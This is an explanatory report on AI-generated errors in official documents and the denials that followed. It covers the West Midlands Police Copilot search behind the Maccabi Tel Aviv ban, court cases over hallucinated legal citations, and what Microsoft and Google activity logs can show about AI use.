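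People seem more comfortable with AI correcting text than rewriting it. In the Reuters Institute survey, 55% of people were comfortable with journalists using AI to edit spelling and grammar, but only 30% with it rewriting articles for different audiences. People who are comfortable with a use may still want to know about it, but the difference suggests that a rule treating all AI assistance alike would not match what most people care about.

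It is hard to decide which edits count as minor. LeeYouk's creator reconsidered whether routine edits should be exempt after discussing how people could misuse them. The grammar add-in in the Ropery example suggested an edit that looked routine but turned two separate facts into a claim that one had caused the other. An exemption for minor help is therefore safer if it depends on whether the AI added or changed a factual claim, rather than on how many words it changed. The officer would still have to compare the old sentence with the new one before deciding that she had nothing to disclose.

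## The West Midlands Police report and the denials to Parliament

The Ropery report is invented, but West Midlands Police produced a similar one in autumn 2025, and MPs asked where one of its sentences came from. Senior officers gave them two wrong explanations before the right one. Many of the letters and transcripts are public because a parliamentary committee and the police inspectorate both investigated.

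The report concerned a football match on 6 November 2025 between Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, and Maccabi Tel Aviv, from Israel. Birmingham City Council issues the ground's safety certificate and takes advice from a safety advisory group, which includes police, officials and councillors. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates, the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the Commons that the council had banned the Israeli club's fans on the group's advice, which followed a police recommendation.

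### From the Copilot search to the ban

The false match entered police planning six weeks before the ban. On 5 September, the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in the UK, and emailed the result to the silver commander, who was in charge of tactics. The silver commander noted it in his plan, according to Guildford's letter of 15 January 2026. The intelligence manager also presented it on 17 September at the first "gold" meeting, where senior officers set the operation's strategy.

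At that stage the force still expected to admit away fans. It changed its mind after reading official Dutch reports and holding a video call on 1 October with Dutch police commanders. The commanders had dealt with serious disorder around Maccabi Tel Aviv's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Nobody recorded the call. A West Midlands chief inspector took notes by hand, turned them into an email on 9 October and did not keep the originals. Cooke's inspectors could not establish exactly what the commanders had said.

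The silver commander briefed the advisory group in person on 7 October, and Cooke found nothing materially inaccurate in what he told them. Two days later the group's chair wrote that the proposal to exclude away fans had been challenged, and asked for a "slightly more clear rationale". The gold commander, who had overall charge of the operation, replied by letter on 10 October. In the letter, the commander put the number of Dutch police at 2,000, claimed that "people were thrown into the river" and described the disorder as "well organised and targeted towards Muslim communities". The Home Affairs Committee later reported that some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search.

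On 16 October the group decided that no away fans should attend. The police gave the group another oral briefing that day, and Cooke found that they did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies. But the chair already had the letter, and Cooke thought the commanders would have had the inaccurate claims in mind when they chose their recommendation.

### The written report of 24 October

The prime minister called the ban "the wrong decision", and the government pressed for other options. The advisory group arranged another meeting for 24 October, and its chair asked the police to set out their information and intelligence in writing. The silver commander's report, dated 23 October, contained far more than the police had told the group in person, including the match against West Ham.

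The invented match was therefore in police files before the ban, but reached the group's papers only a week after it. Later accounts tend to be unclear about this timing. The committee's chair, Dame Karen Bradley, told the Commons that the invented match was one of the reasons cited for the ban, according to Hansard's *Home Affairs Committee* (2026). The IOPC has described the written report as underpinning the decision. The report cannot have influenced the decision of 16 October, because nobody had written it yet. It could have helped keep the ban in place, since the group's chair intended the second meeting as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". Maccabi Tel Aviv did not take up its tickets, and its match went ahead without away fans.

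Besides the match, Cooke listed seven inaccurate or exaggerated claims in the report, all about Amsterdam.

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave the number as 1,200 and said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli armed forces | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
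| 500–600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Some fans targeted individuals, but there was no significant disorder outside the city centre, and the city's Muslim neighbourhoods are generally further out |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports record three incidents involving flags, and the Dutch police knew of one flag that someone had pulled down |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions an assault on one driver, and people also damaged other vehicles |
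| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi Tel Aviv supporter into a canal, and the attackers were apparently pro-Palestinian |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

### Which of the errors came from AI

Guildford eventually confirmed that the reference to the West Ham match came from Copilot. The reference probably had little to do with the ban, because it did not mention any trouble at the match, and the force went on planning for away fans for almost a month after it had the information in early September.

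Guildford told MPs that the error had "no material impact" on the report, according to the Home Affairs Committee's transcript of 1 December. He may be right about the conclusion, but the match was also a missed chance to find out how little checking the force had done. Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, told the committee that West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos on the day in question. If the police believed that Maccabi Tel Aviv had visited London two years earlier, he would have expected them to ask the Metropolitan Police how its fans had behaved. A phone call would have exposed the mistake and might have led them to real evidence, because the club had played at Chelsea and Stoke some years before.

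Before anyone searched the web, a football officer had looked in the national police system for football intelligence and found nothing relevant. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, told the Home Affairs Committee in January that officers file reports there if a match produces notable incidents. The empty result was therefore weak evidence that the club's earlier visits had passed off quietly. Staff instead treated it as a gap in their information, which Copilot's output then filled.

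The claims about Amsterdam mattered more, because the disorder there changed the force's mind. They are also much harder to trace. The Home Affairs Committee's report attributes some of them to a Copilot query but does not identify which ones or reproduce the query. Another possible source is the call with the Dutch commanders. Guildford told MPs that they had described attacks on taxi drivers, torn-down flags and people in the river, but the Dutch police dispute much of the force's account. Because the handwritten notes are gone and the query is unpublished, an outsider cannot tell whether most of the claims in the table came from a language model, a misunderstanding on the call or careless reading.

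Even where a claim came from Copilot, it was not necessarily a hallucination. Mann told the committee that people on all sides had greatly exaggerated the events in Amsterdam, so a model could have accurately summarised an exaggerated article. The MP David Reed told the Commons that, to his knowledge, this was the first time a public body had based a decision on a hallucination. The West Ham match is a poor example of this, because the advisory group heard about it after the first decision. The letter of 10 October came before that decision, but nobody has shown publicly which of its claims a model invented.

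Some of the errors look like human mistakes. The force and the Dutch police explain the figure of 5,000 officers differently, but neither explanation involves AI. Mann thought the figure of 500–600 fans came from adding together two separate groups: about 400 Israelis in a casino, whom another group was waiting to ambush, and 50 to 70 who had had an altercation with taxi drivers. Either a tired officer or a model summarising several reports at once could make that mistake.

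All seven Amsterdam claims made the disorder, or the visiting fans' part in it, look worse than the evidence supported. Cooke attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes, and the committee agreed. Some of the claims could still have come from AI, because officers would have been less likely to catch a model's false statement if they weren't looking for reasons to doubt it.

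The police report was one-sided about where the danger lay, and the use of AI does not explain why. The police had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were planning to "arm themselves" against the visitors, and Bradley told the Commons that the force did not pass this on to the advisory group. The force also failed to consult the local Jewish community before recommending the ban.

### The two denials

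Mann gave evidence on 1 December, just before Guildford, and read the West Ham passage aloud to show that it was false. Guildford immediately agreed that it was false. According to the Home Affairs Committee's transcript, he said he had been told it came from "some social media scraping", meaning the automated collection of posts. Paul Kohler, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether the force had done an AI search and put the result straight into the report. "No, not at all," Guildford replied, and described how the force searches social media to see what is trending.

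Over the next five weeks, Guildford had several reminders that the question was still open. UK Parliament's *Football Policing* (2025), a dated list of the inquiry's documents, shows that the committee wrote to him on 9 December and he replied on 19 December. The week after the hearing, The JC, a Jewish newspaper, published *West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban*. Guildford himself said the matter had also been raised in the House of Commons.

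When Guildford returned on 6 January, Kohler asked whether he still maintained that nobody had used AI tools to prepare the report. Guildford said yes, and that he had a note on the subject. According to the Home Affairs Committee's transcript, he said an officer had found nothing in the national football system and "basically googled" the last match. He later described the mistake as "one individual doing one Google search". Mike O'Hara, the assistant chief constable who had taken over as gold commander on 17 October, told the MPs, "AI was not used."

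Guildford had given the inspectorate the same answer. But Cooke's team also interviewed someone else from the force, who told them clearly that the match came from a Copilot search. Cooke did not publish the interviewee's name or the date of the interview.

Guildford learned about Copilot on 9 January, while the force was preparing its response to the inspectorate. He wrote to Bradley on 12 January, and the committee published his letter two days later. Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full* (2026) reprints it. Guildford apologised on behalf of himself and O'Hara, and wrote that advisers had told him before the hearing that the match came from Google. He added that his belief was "honestly held".

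### How the wrong answer reached Parliament

The Google search did take place. The dedicated football officer used Google and the intelligence manager used Copilot to look for the same fact, and Guildford acknowledged both searches in his letter of 15 January. The people who briefed him for the hearing seem to have found only the Google search. It was a plausible explanation for the false entry in the report, so nobody had an obvious reason to look for a second search.

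It is still unclear what the Google search returned. In his correction, Guildford wrote that he and O'Hara understood that the match had "only" come from Google, which could mean that both searches returned it. If so, the football officer may have read an AI Overview, as Bradley suspected when she asked about Google's AI function. Guildford did not answer her question in either of his letters.

O'Hara told the Home Affairs Committee that someone had presented the research at the first gold meeting, long before the ban. He offered this as evidence that the force had not been looking for excuses. Guildford's later letter shows that the intelligence manager presented the Copilot result at that same meeting. O'Hara apparently knew when the information entered the operation but not which program it came from. He had not yet taken command in September, and he told the MPs that he was going by what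 he had read.

The force's official position may have made the denial easier to believe. Bradley told the Commons that West Midlands Police was considering the use of AI at the time but had not authorised it, according to Hansard. A chief constable who knows that his force has not approved any AI tools could sincerely say "We do not use AI", but staff may still have used them. Kohler asked about one report, but Guildford answered for the whole force, so a single unauthorised AI search would have made his answer false.

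The Home Affairs Committee does not say who in the force already knew about Copilot, or why the information did not reach the two most senior witnesses. Copilot's logs might have settled the matter without anyone having to speak up, if the force had kept them and someone had checked.

### The committee's verdict on the chief constable

The committee accepted that Guildford had not meant to mislead it, but criticised him for failing to establish the facts.

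In his defence, the chief constable of a large force cannot inspect every search his staff make, and he had asked about this one and received a specific answer. However, he was willing to go further when he thought a point was important. In December he told the Home Affairs Committee that he had sat down with the chief inspector who spoke to the Dutch police, because he wanted to check the detail personally. Nothing in his published evidence suggests that he did the same with the people who had searched for the match.

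Guildford should also have been worried that his explanation had changed from collecting social media posts to typing a question into Google. If the first account was wrong, whoever supplied it had not known what happened, and the second needed better support than a note. He could have asked to see the search result, which the silver commander had received by email.

The Home Affairs Committee criticised the force as well as Guildford. It thought that the force should have briefed both him and O'Hara accurately, and that MPs should not have needed two hearings and a written correction to get a straight answer. It saw the wrong answers as further evidence of the carelessness that had let false claims into the police report, and recommended that the force's next permanent chief constable prioritise transparency and attention to detail. Bradley was blunter in the Commons, complaining of "complacent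 platitudes followed by humble apologies".

### Consequences

Cooke's letter came out on 14 January. That day Mahmood told the Commons that she had no confidence in Guildford but could not dismiss him, as westmidlands.news reported. He left the force on 16 January and received a payment of £57,800, according to The Droitwich Standard's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026). The denials were only part of the reason for the pressure on him, since Cooke had also criticised the force for its biased assessment, poor record keeping and failure to consult Jewish residents.

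In its response to the Home Affairs Committee, published on 29 April 2026, the government noted that the force had reviewed its internal processes. The government's main commitments concern safety advisory groups, whose guidance the Cabinet Office is revising so that members can better challenge what they hear. This could help against any unsupported claim, whether or not AI produced it. The government declined for now to create a formal way to escalate contentious cases. In its final report in September, the inspectorate called on the government to review public safety arrangements at events, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

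Individual blame has not been settled. On 26 August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating five people, having examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. It saw an indication that three of them (Guildford, a senior officer and a member of staff) may have committed gross misconduct. It is investigating the other two, both senior officers, for possible misconduct.

Only the allegation against the staff member mentions AI. This person allegedly took inaccurate information from "AI searches" and did nothing afterwards to keep it out of briefings. The senior officer allegedly failed to ensure the written report was accurate. The published allegation against Guildford is that he may not have scrutinised that report properly, and it does not mention what he told Parliament. The IOPC has not made findings against any of the five, and it stresses that a notice of investigation does not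 necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

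## Denials and wrong explanations in courts and government

When a court filing cites a decision that does not exist, the judge can order the lawyer to explain in writing where the citation came from. Lawyers have given many of these explanations since 2023, and judges have tested some of them. These cases are the best public evidence of how people account for AI text after someone else finds a mistake in it.

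### What the known cases cover

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a list kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, covers court decisions from around the world in which a party relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations. The list grew from 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026 to 2,184 by 10 October, of which 1,492 came from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that analysed the American entries. Those involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Most of the others involve people who represented themselves.

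These figures cover only the incidents that courts detected and wrote about. A fake case is relatively easy to detect because anyone with access to a legal database can look it up. A real case that a model has misdescribed is harder to spot, and judges have no reason to question accurate AI text. The list therefore can't show how often lawyers use AI without saying so, or how often AI misleads them.

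Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers list the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT is the tool named most often in the rest, but between 30 and 40 entries name a product sold to lawyers, such as an AI feature in the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis.

### Tools that lawyers did not recognise as AI, or as risky

The clearest case about a search summary is *Oneto v. Watson*, in the Northern District of California. In July 2025, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín ordered a lawyer, Edward Quesada, to explain two nonexistent cases in his brief. In a written declaration, he denied using AI to find or create any of the cases he cited. He said he hadn't known Google had an AI feature when he prepared the brief, had learned of it from his son after the hearing, and now thought he might have pasted in material from an AI Overview without realising. He also reported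 a third fake case that the judge had not mentioned.

The order does not mention any check of Quesada's browsing history. The judge relied on his own concession that an Overview was the only source anyone had suggested. That explanation is plausible, but nobody confirmed it.

Quesada also said he had meant to delete the cases because he hadn't read them, but had run out of time. The judge fined him $1,000, ordered him to take a course on AI ethics and sent her order to the State Bar. She accepted that he had apparently not relied on AI knowingly, but held that his failure to recognise it fell short of his obligations and suggested that he had not kept up with relevant technology, as California's competence rules require.

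Other explanations that mention Google are even less specific. A New York lawyer quoted in 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* said a clerk had "used Google for research". Like the West Midlands officer's Google search, that could mean an AI Overview or an ordinary search unrelated to the false citations. In a 2026 Oregon case, it was also unclear whether the lawyer's office had used only Google's generated answers or other chatbots as well, according to Gizmodo's *Attorney Hit With Historic Fine for Citing AI-Generated Cases*.

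In Alabama, James Johnson knew that chatbots could invent cases but didn't expect a tool in his word processor to do the same. He was writing a motion from a hospital where a relative was recovering from surgery. His usual research service required him to open a browser, but a plug-in called Ghostwriter Legal "appeared automatically in the sidebar of Word", he wrote in a filing quoted in *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted for using AI* (Belanger, 2025).

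Judge Terry Moorer checked this explanation against the product's own information, which made clear that Ghostwriter Legal used ChatGPT by default. He fined Johnson $5,000 and called the misconduct "more than mere recklessness", according to Fox News' *Federal judge fines, reprimands lawyer who used AI to draft court filings*. Johnson's client, a criminal defendant with a publicly funded lawyer, told the court he had lost confidence in Johnson and asked for a new lawyer. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court orders on AI, reports that Moorer also referred Johnson to the panel that decides which lawyers can take publicly funded cases. Johnson told Belanger that the court had made "plainly erroneous findings of fact" and that he was appealing.

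In an explanation that 404 Media published, a lawyer in Washington, DC described using Lexis's AI assistant as a search engine, ignoring its warning to check citations, and then editing the brief with Grammarly and ProWritingAid. One edit used ProWritingAid to replace every square bracket with a parenthesis. The lawyer claimed not to have known that quotations "had been added" or that one case did not exist, and spent a day with IT staff looking for the cause.

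The published accounts do not establish which program caused which error. The bracket edit alone could have damaged accurate quotations, since lawyers use square brackets to mark changes to quoted text, but it would not explain an invented case. Judge Amit Mehta found errors in the citations of all nine cases in the brief and ordered the lawyer to pay the other side's fees and costs, according to the National Law Review's *More Sanctions + Inquiries Against Lawyers + Judges for Cite Hallucinations* (2025). The penalty did not depend on which program was at fault, because the lawyer had not checked the final version.

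### Drafts from someone else

404 Media examined dozens of cases and found that lawyers most often blame an assistant. The explanation can be sincere. A Texas lawyer who still used a dictation phone discovered that his law clerk had used AI to draft a filing. He then banned AI because "Counsel doesn't use artificial intelligence, so neither shall his staff". More usefully, he also required staff to give him a printout of every case they cite, with the relevant passage marked.

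A draft can also pass between experienced lawyers without any mention of AI. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, the lawyer Copeland used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini to prepare an outline, which he sent to colleagues who turned it into a brief. When Wilner, who was reviewing the brief for the court, asked about two false citations, an associate thanked him for catching errors that someone had "inadvertently included". According to *Judge slams lawyers for 'bogus AI-generated research'*, the replacement brief contained more made-up material. Wilner learned about the AI only after he ordered the lawyers to explain. In a declaration quoted by the ABA Journal, Copeland took the blame for not telling his colleagues how he had made the outline.

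In a 2026 New York case, *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect*, a junior lawyer falsely denied using AI. Her supervisor believed the firm had recently acquired an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw, and told the court he didn't know how to use AI. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026) reports that the court counted his ignorance against him, because a supervisor needs to understand that someone must verify AI-produced citations. The court fined each lawyer $1,000 and ordered the firm to pay $8,000 towards the other side's costs.

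### The wrong tool, or a typing error

A lawyer in Louisiana apologised "in the interest of transparency and candor" for false citations and said that Westlaw Precision, an AI-assisted research tool, had produced them. When the judge asked for the research history, the lawyer could not supply it. The citations had come from another lawyer, who was suspended from practice, and she had only assumed that he used Westlaw. According to Belanger, she then "agreed that Westlaw did not generate the fabricated citations", and the judge ordered her to pay $1,000. The published account doesn't identify the tool that the suspended lawyer used.

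Her first explanation was detailed and contrite, and she admitted using AI, so a reader might easily have believed it. The judge discovered the mistake by asking for a record that should have existed if the explanation were true.

When there is no research history, the false citation itself may contain evidence. In *Hill v. Workday*, a 2025 case in the Northern District of California, Katherine Cervantes first called a false citation an inadvertent error and implied that Westlaw's citation-copying tool had malfunctioned. At the hearing, she said she had used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI assistant, for the first time, and suggested that something had gone wrong when she pasted the citation into Word. The judge thought a malfunction or copying error "highly improbable" because no part of the citation matched any other part, and he sanctioned her.

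In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit used similar reasoning to reject two lawyers' claim that their citations to nonexistent cases were typing errors. The table compares the false citations from both disputes with the real cases the lawyers said they had meant. In the last two rows, the numbers give the volume and first page in a published series of decisions.

| Citation in the brief | Real case the lawyers offered instead |
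|---|---|
| *South Pointe Wholesale v. Vilardi*, No. 16-CV-6758, a New York federal court, 2 May 2017 | A case of the same name, No. 1:17-CV-00052, a Kentucky federal court, 5 September 2017 |
| *Eduardo v. Garland*, 28 F.4th 742 (2022) | *Udo v. Garland*, 32 F.4th 1198 (2022) |
| *Lay v. Holder*, 729 F.3d 962 (2013) | *Lai v. Holder*, 764 F.3d 1098 (2014) |

A person who mistypes a citation usually gets one part wrong. A language model generates each part as likely-looking text, so every number can be wrong in a citation that looks normal. The comparison is therefore good evidence against a typing error, though it can't identify the product. It is also of little help with ordinary prose, such as the sentence about the Ropery's two assaults, which has no docket number to compare.

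### A changing story and false denials

Innocent Chinweze, a New York lawyer, first told a court that he had used "Westlaw supported by Google Co-Pilot". No product has that name, and Copilot belongs to Microsoft. He said he hadn't known that such tools could make up cases. He then claimed that malware and someone with remote access to his computer had changed his citations between 9 April 2025, when he prepared the document, and 21 April, when he filed it.

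A correct draft from 9 April would have supported that claim, but Judge Kimon Thermos found no evidence that one existed. Chinweze asked to call an expert on the hacking, but after the lunch break he dropped the request and returned to his first explanation. On the day of the hearing, he had also filed an 88-page document into which he had copied a notice warning that AI had helped write some of its case summaries. Such labels usually get lost when generated text is copied. The judge fined him $1,000 and referred him to a disciplinary committee.

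Some lawyers have knowingly made false denials of AI use. In an Alabama bankruptcy case, Cassie Preston admitted she had "misled the Court" by denying it when she knew someone at her firm had used AI. Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025) reports that the judge publicly reprimanded her but did not sanction her firm. Ropes & Gray adds that the judge withdrew her permission to appear in the case and required her firm to certify that it was taking steps to prevent a repeat.

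Publicly paid lawyers have also given misleading answers. *United States v. Hayes*, in the Eastern District of California, involved an assistant federal defender, who represents people who can't afford a lawyer. The court found that his answer about the source of false citations "was not accurate and was misleading" and fined him $1,500, according to *AI in the courts* (Ehrlich, 2025). In *Fivehouse*, a 2026 case, an assistant US attorney lost their job after misusing AI and not being fully candid about it, according to the New York State Bar Association.

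The association says there is no shame in using generative AI, so it is unclear why lawyers so often deny it. They may fear losing trust, as people who disclosed using AI did in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. A lawyer who has just cited a fake case in a filing also has more to lose than those people did.

### *LNU v. Blanche*

On 3 June 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, issued the most detailed ruling on denying AI use. Mike Sethi and William Rounds represented a family seeking asylum. Their opening brief cited the two nonexistent cases in the table and attributed two quotations to decisions that did not contain them. The government's lawyers did not point out the false citations in their reply.

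Rounds found the nonexistent cases himself while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then filed a correction that called them "typographical errors" and substituted the real ones. When the judges asked Rounds about the errors, he said three times that AI had not been used. A few minutes later, after more questions, he conceded that AI use was "possible". He also revealed that an unlicensed law graduate had drafted the brief and that no licensed lawyer had read the cases.

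The judges ordered both men to explain. The men answered that they hadn't suspected AI because their firm prohibited it, but they now accepted that AI was probably the source. The court called the policy irrelevant because it did not make a typing error any more plausible. As in the West Midlands case, staff could have used AI without permission.

The Ninth Circuit also read the substitute cases. Sethi had cited "Eduardo" to show that reports on conditions in a country can support an asylum seeker's account. *Udo*, its substitute, mentions such reports only once, in a statement that those in an earlier case had little value as evidence. The judges inferred that the lawyers had looked for the closest real names to hide where the false ones came from.

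The court then inferred that Rounds had known his denials were false. This is the most debatable part of the ruling, because someone who admits that AI use was possible has not admitted knowing about it. The court also made a narrower, stronger argument that even if Rounds did not know that anyone had used AI, he could not have known that nobody had. "Candor requires admissions of uncertainty", the judges wrote. Under that standard, a sincere person can breach the duty of honesty by giving a definite answer to a question they haven't investigated.

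In another case, Sethi replaced two invented citations and described them only as "errors". According to the court, a lawyer who discovers a hallucination in a filing must tell the court and the other side immediately, describe the kind of error and explain how it happened, so a vague correction also breaches this duty.

The judges fined Sethi and Rounds $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before the court for six months. For two years, every lawyer at their firm must state in each filing, under penalty of perjury, whether they used generative AI and, if so, which tool. The court said the sanctions were severe because of the repeated lack of candour, and that lesser ones might have been enough if the correction had disclosed the AI use and included an apology. The lawyers' clients had already won their petition in November 2025.

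The judges also wrote that there is "no upside to denying the use of generative AI". That is true once a court is asking about a fake case, because the penalty for filing it does not depend on who or what invented it. It is less obviously true before the court asks. The government had not mentioned the false citations in its reply, and a lawyer who expects nobody to notice them may still think it is better to say nothing.

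### When "I did not know" is credible, and why it does not excuse the filing

A claim of ignorance is most believable when a product displays generated text the user did not ask for. Quesada's explanation fits that description. Johnson's is weaker because he chose to use the plug-in, and the plug-in's own information disclosed that it used ChatGPT. The Washington lawyer's explanation about Lexis is weaker still, because the lawyer admitted ignoring a warning.

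An explanation is also more credible if it is specific enough to check and the person doesn't wait to offer it until an earlier one has been disproved. Quesada named a product, volunteered a third fake case and admitted, against his own interest, that he hadn't read any of the cases. Chinweze's malware story would have cleared him, but he had no draft to support it.

Even a credible explanation rarely excuses a lawyer, because the rule that lawyers break in these cases applies whether or not they used AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. Courts judge this objectively, so a lawyer can break the rule without acting in bad faith. Quesada's ignorance of Overviews explains how the three cases got into his draft, but he would have found that they did not exist if he had tried to read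 them, wherever he thought they came from.

According to the Ninth Circuit, the breach occurs "at the point of signing and filing". Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) reports that a California state court took the same position in December 2025, when it ordered a lawyer to pay $7,500 whether or not he had used AI. In Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), Carla Wale, director of the law library at the University of Washington School of Law, said she saw no consensus on AI ethics beyond "You have to make sure it's correct".

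The defence is stronger against a duty to disclose. Martínez-Olguín's standing order requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any AI-generated content and to keep a record of their prompts. Quesada could not have done either for text that he believed came from an ordinary search, yet she listed the order among the rules he had violated. She reasoned that a competent lawyer would have recognised the feature. That seems harsh for 2025 but will become easier to defend as the summaries become more familiar. Some judges are already impatient with lawyers who don't know the risks. Michael Slade, a bankruptcy judge in Illinois, wrote that any lawyer unaware of the danger of using generative AI for legal research "is living in a cloud".

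Honest ignorance can still reduce a penalty, but not reliably. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court said in February 2026 that it would probably have imposed less than $2,500 if the lawyer had been more forthcoming, according to Vaquill. But Johnson admitted using Ghostwriter Legal and was fined five times as much as Chinweze, whose story changed twice. Moorer gave other reasons for the size of Johnson's fine, including the cost to public funds and his view that small fines were not working.

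### Court orders and a government report

Judges can also sign text that a model wrote. In the California case of *Campos & Munoz*, a lawyer drafted a proposed order containing fake citations, according to AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap*. The trial court signed the order, which gave the false cases a judge's authority.

In July 2025, two federal judges issued orders with factual and other errors, then withdrew them after lawyers pointed out the errors. The public did not learn at the time what had caused them. The National Law Review reported that in October Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges to ask whether they had used generative AI. In replies that Grassley published later that month, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey said a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and Judge Henry Wingate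 of Mississippi said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to help with drafting. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

A lawyer who cites a fake case in a filing can expect the court to order an explanation. The lawyers who noticed the judges' mistakes could not order the judges to explain them, and an answer came only three months later, after a senator sent a letter.

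Deloitte, a consulting firm, also disclosed its use of AI only after an outsider found mistakes. In mid-2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by Deloitte on the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist. A corrected version in October removed the false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, and added a disclosure that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to the disclosure, the department had licensed the tool and hosted it on its own cloud account. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its contract, which was worth about A$440,000.

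## What activity logs and document histories can show

The Louisiana lawyer who blamed Westlaw for her false citations withdrew that explanation after a judge asked for the research history and she could not produce it. Office software creates similar histories, which can often show that an employee used an AI feature on a particular day. The text it produced is harder to recover, and a summary on a public search page may leave almost no trace.

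### Activity logs for workplace assistants

Microsoft's log is part of Purview, its set of compliance tools. If an organisation has turned auditing on, the software adds a record whenever an employee uses Copilot. According to Microsoft, the record identifies the user, the time, the program and any files or emails Copilot opened to answer the request. It also shows whether Copilot was used in the pane beside a Word document or wrote directly on the page, and whether it searched the public web.

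Suppose the licensing officer had asked Copilot in Word about the Ropery instead of searching Google. The log would show, to the minute, when she used Copilot in the licensing report, and that Copilot ran a web search. It would not contain her question or the answer, because it identifies each message only by a number. The council could therefore prove that she used Copilot while working on the report, but not that a particular sentence came from Copilot.

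Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit records for 180 days by default. The premium version of its audit service keeps records of email, file storage and sign-ins for a year, but the default for Copilot records is still 180 days. Organisations can set their own retention periods of up to ten years.

The default retention period would have been long enough to help Guildford. The West Midlands intelligence manager used Copilot on 5 September 2025. If that happened on a force account with auditing turned on, the record would have been kept until early March 2026. That was well after both of Guildford's appearances before MPs, but an investigator who first looked that summer would have been too late to find it.

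Copilot audit records also do not identify the device, and auditing does not cover Copilot in Teams when transcripts are off, according to a Microsoft training page. Organisations can log the use of other companies' AI products, but Microsoft charges separately for this. *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders*, from Office 365 for IT Pros, notes reported omissions in assistant logs, so an empty search result does not prove that nobody used AI.

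Google keeps a comparable log for Gemini, its assistant in programs such as Docs and Gmail. *Gemini for Workspace log events* lists the fields, which include the user's email address, the time, the program, the device and the type of action, such as generating or summarising text. The fields do not include the wording of prompts or answers. Other logs show what Gemini read. Google (2024) added records of the files Gemini opens in Drive, its file-storage service, and *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) announced similar records for the content of emails.

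An administrator can easily misread search results in Google's log. The search covers only the last seven days unless the administrator changes the dates. A search for an employee's new name will miss everything she did under her old one. Google also classes events as "inactive" when it does not consider the user to be actively engaging with Gemini, so a count of only active use will leave them out.

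### Stored prompts and answers

Microsoft stores the text of a Copilot conversation separately from the audit record. It copies prompts and answers to a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, where compliance staff can find them with the search tools they use for legal cases. The text may still be there when it no longer appears in Copilot, and Microsoft advises organisations to rely on those search tools rather than on what they can see in Copilot.

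The organisation decides how long to keep these copies. Microsoft used to apply the same retention settings to Copilot conversations and Teams chats, but now lets organisations set them separately. Depending on those settings, an investigator may find the audit record of a conversation whose text no longer exists, or the text of a conversation whose audit record has expired.

Google's archive tool, Vault, can keep conversations from the Gemini app even if the user deletes them. However, Tax Heal's *Google Vault now supports retention rules and litigation holds for Gemini app*, a repost of a product announcement, reports that Vault does not keep text from features such as "Help me write" in Docs and Gmail in the same way. This exception matters because staff may not think of such features as AI. An activity log may show that an employee used one, but a reader may have to work out from the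 document what Gemini wrote.

### Browser history and the gap in institutional logs

The logs described so far cover accounts that the institution controls. In the Ropery example, the licensing officer used an ordinary Google search, which would not appear in the council's Copilot or Gemini logs. A manager could search both sets of logs, find nothing and tell councillors in good faith that nobody used AI.

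Her browser history would be more useful, because the address of a Google results page normally includes the search terms. It could show what she searched for and when, but not whether an AI Overview appeared or what it said. The council's network log might show even less, since an encrypted connection usually hides everything in the address after the site's name. How long the history lasts depends on the browser, the council's settings and whether she clears it. If she searched on her own phone using mobile data, the council would have no record of the search.

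Repeating the search later is a poor substitute for a saved copy. Google may produce a different AI Overview or none at all. Even if the answer in December is correct, the answer in May may have been wrong.

When an employee uses a personal chatbot account, the employer may be able to see that someone visited the site, but only the employee and the AI company have the conversation. If the employee used the chatbot without logging in, even she may be unable to retrieve it.

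### Document versions and pasted links

Word and Google Docs can keep earlier versions of files stored online. These versions show roughly when a passage appeared and whose account added it. If a polished paragraph appears all at once, the writer probably pasted it, but the text could have come from a chatbot, a website, an email or the writer's own notes. Gradual typing is weak evidence of human authorship, because people can retype generated text.

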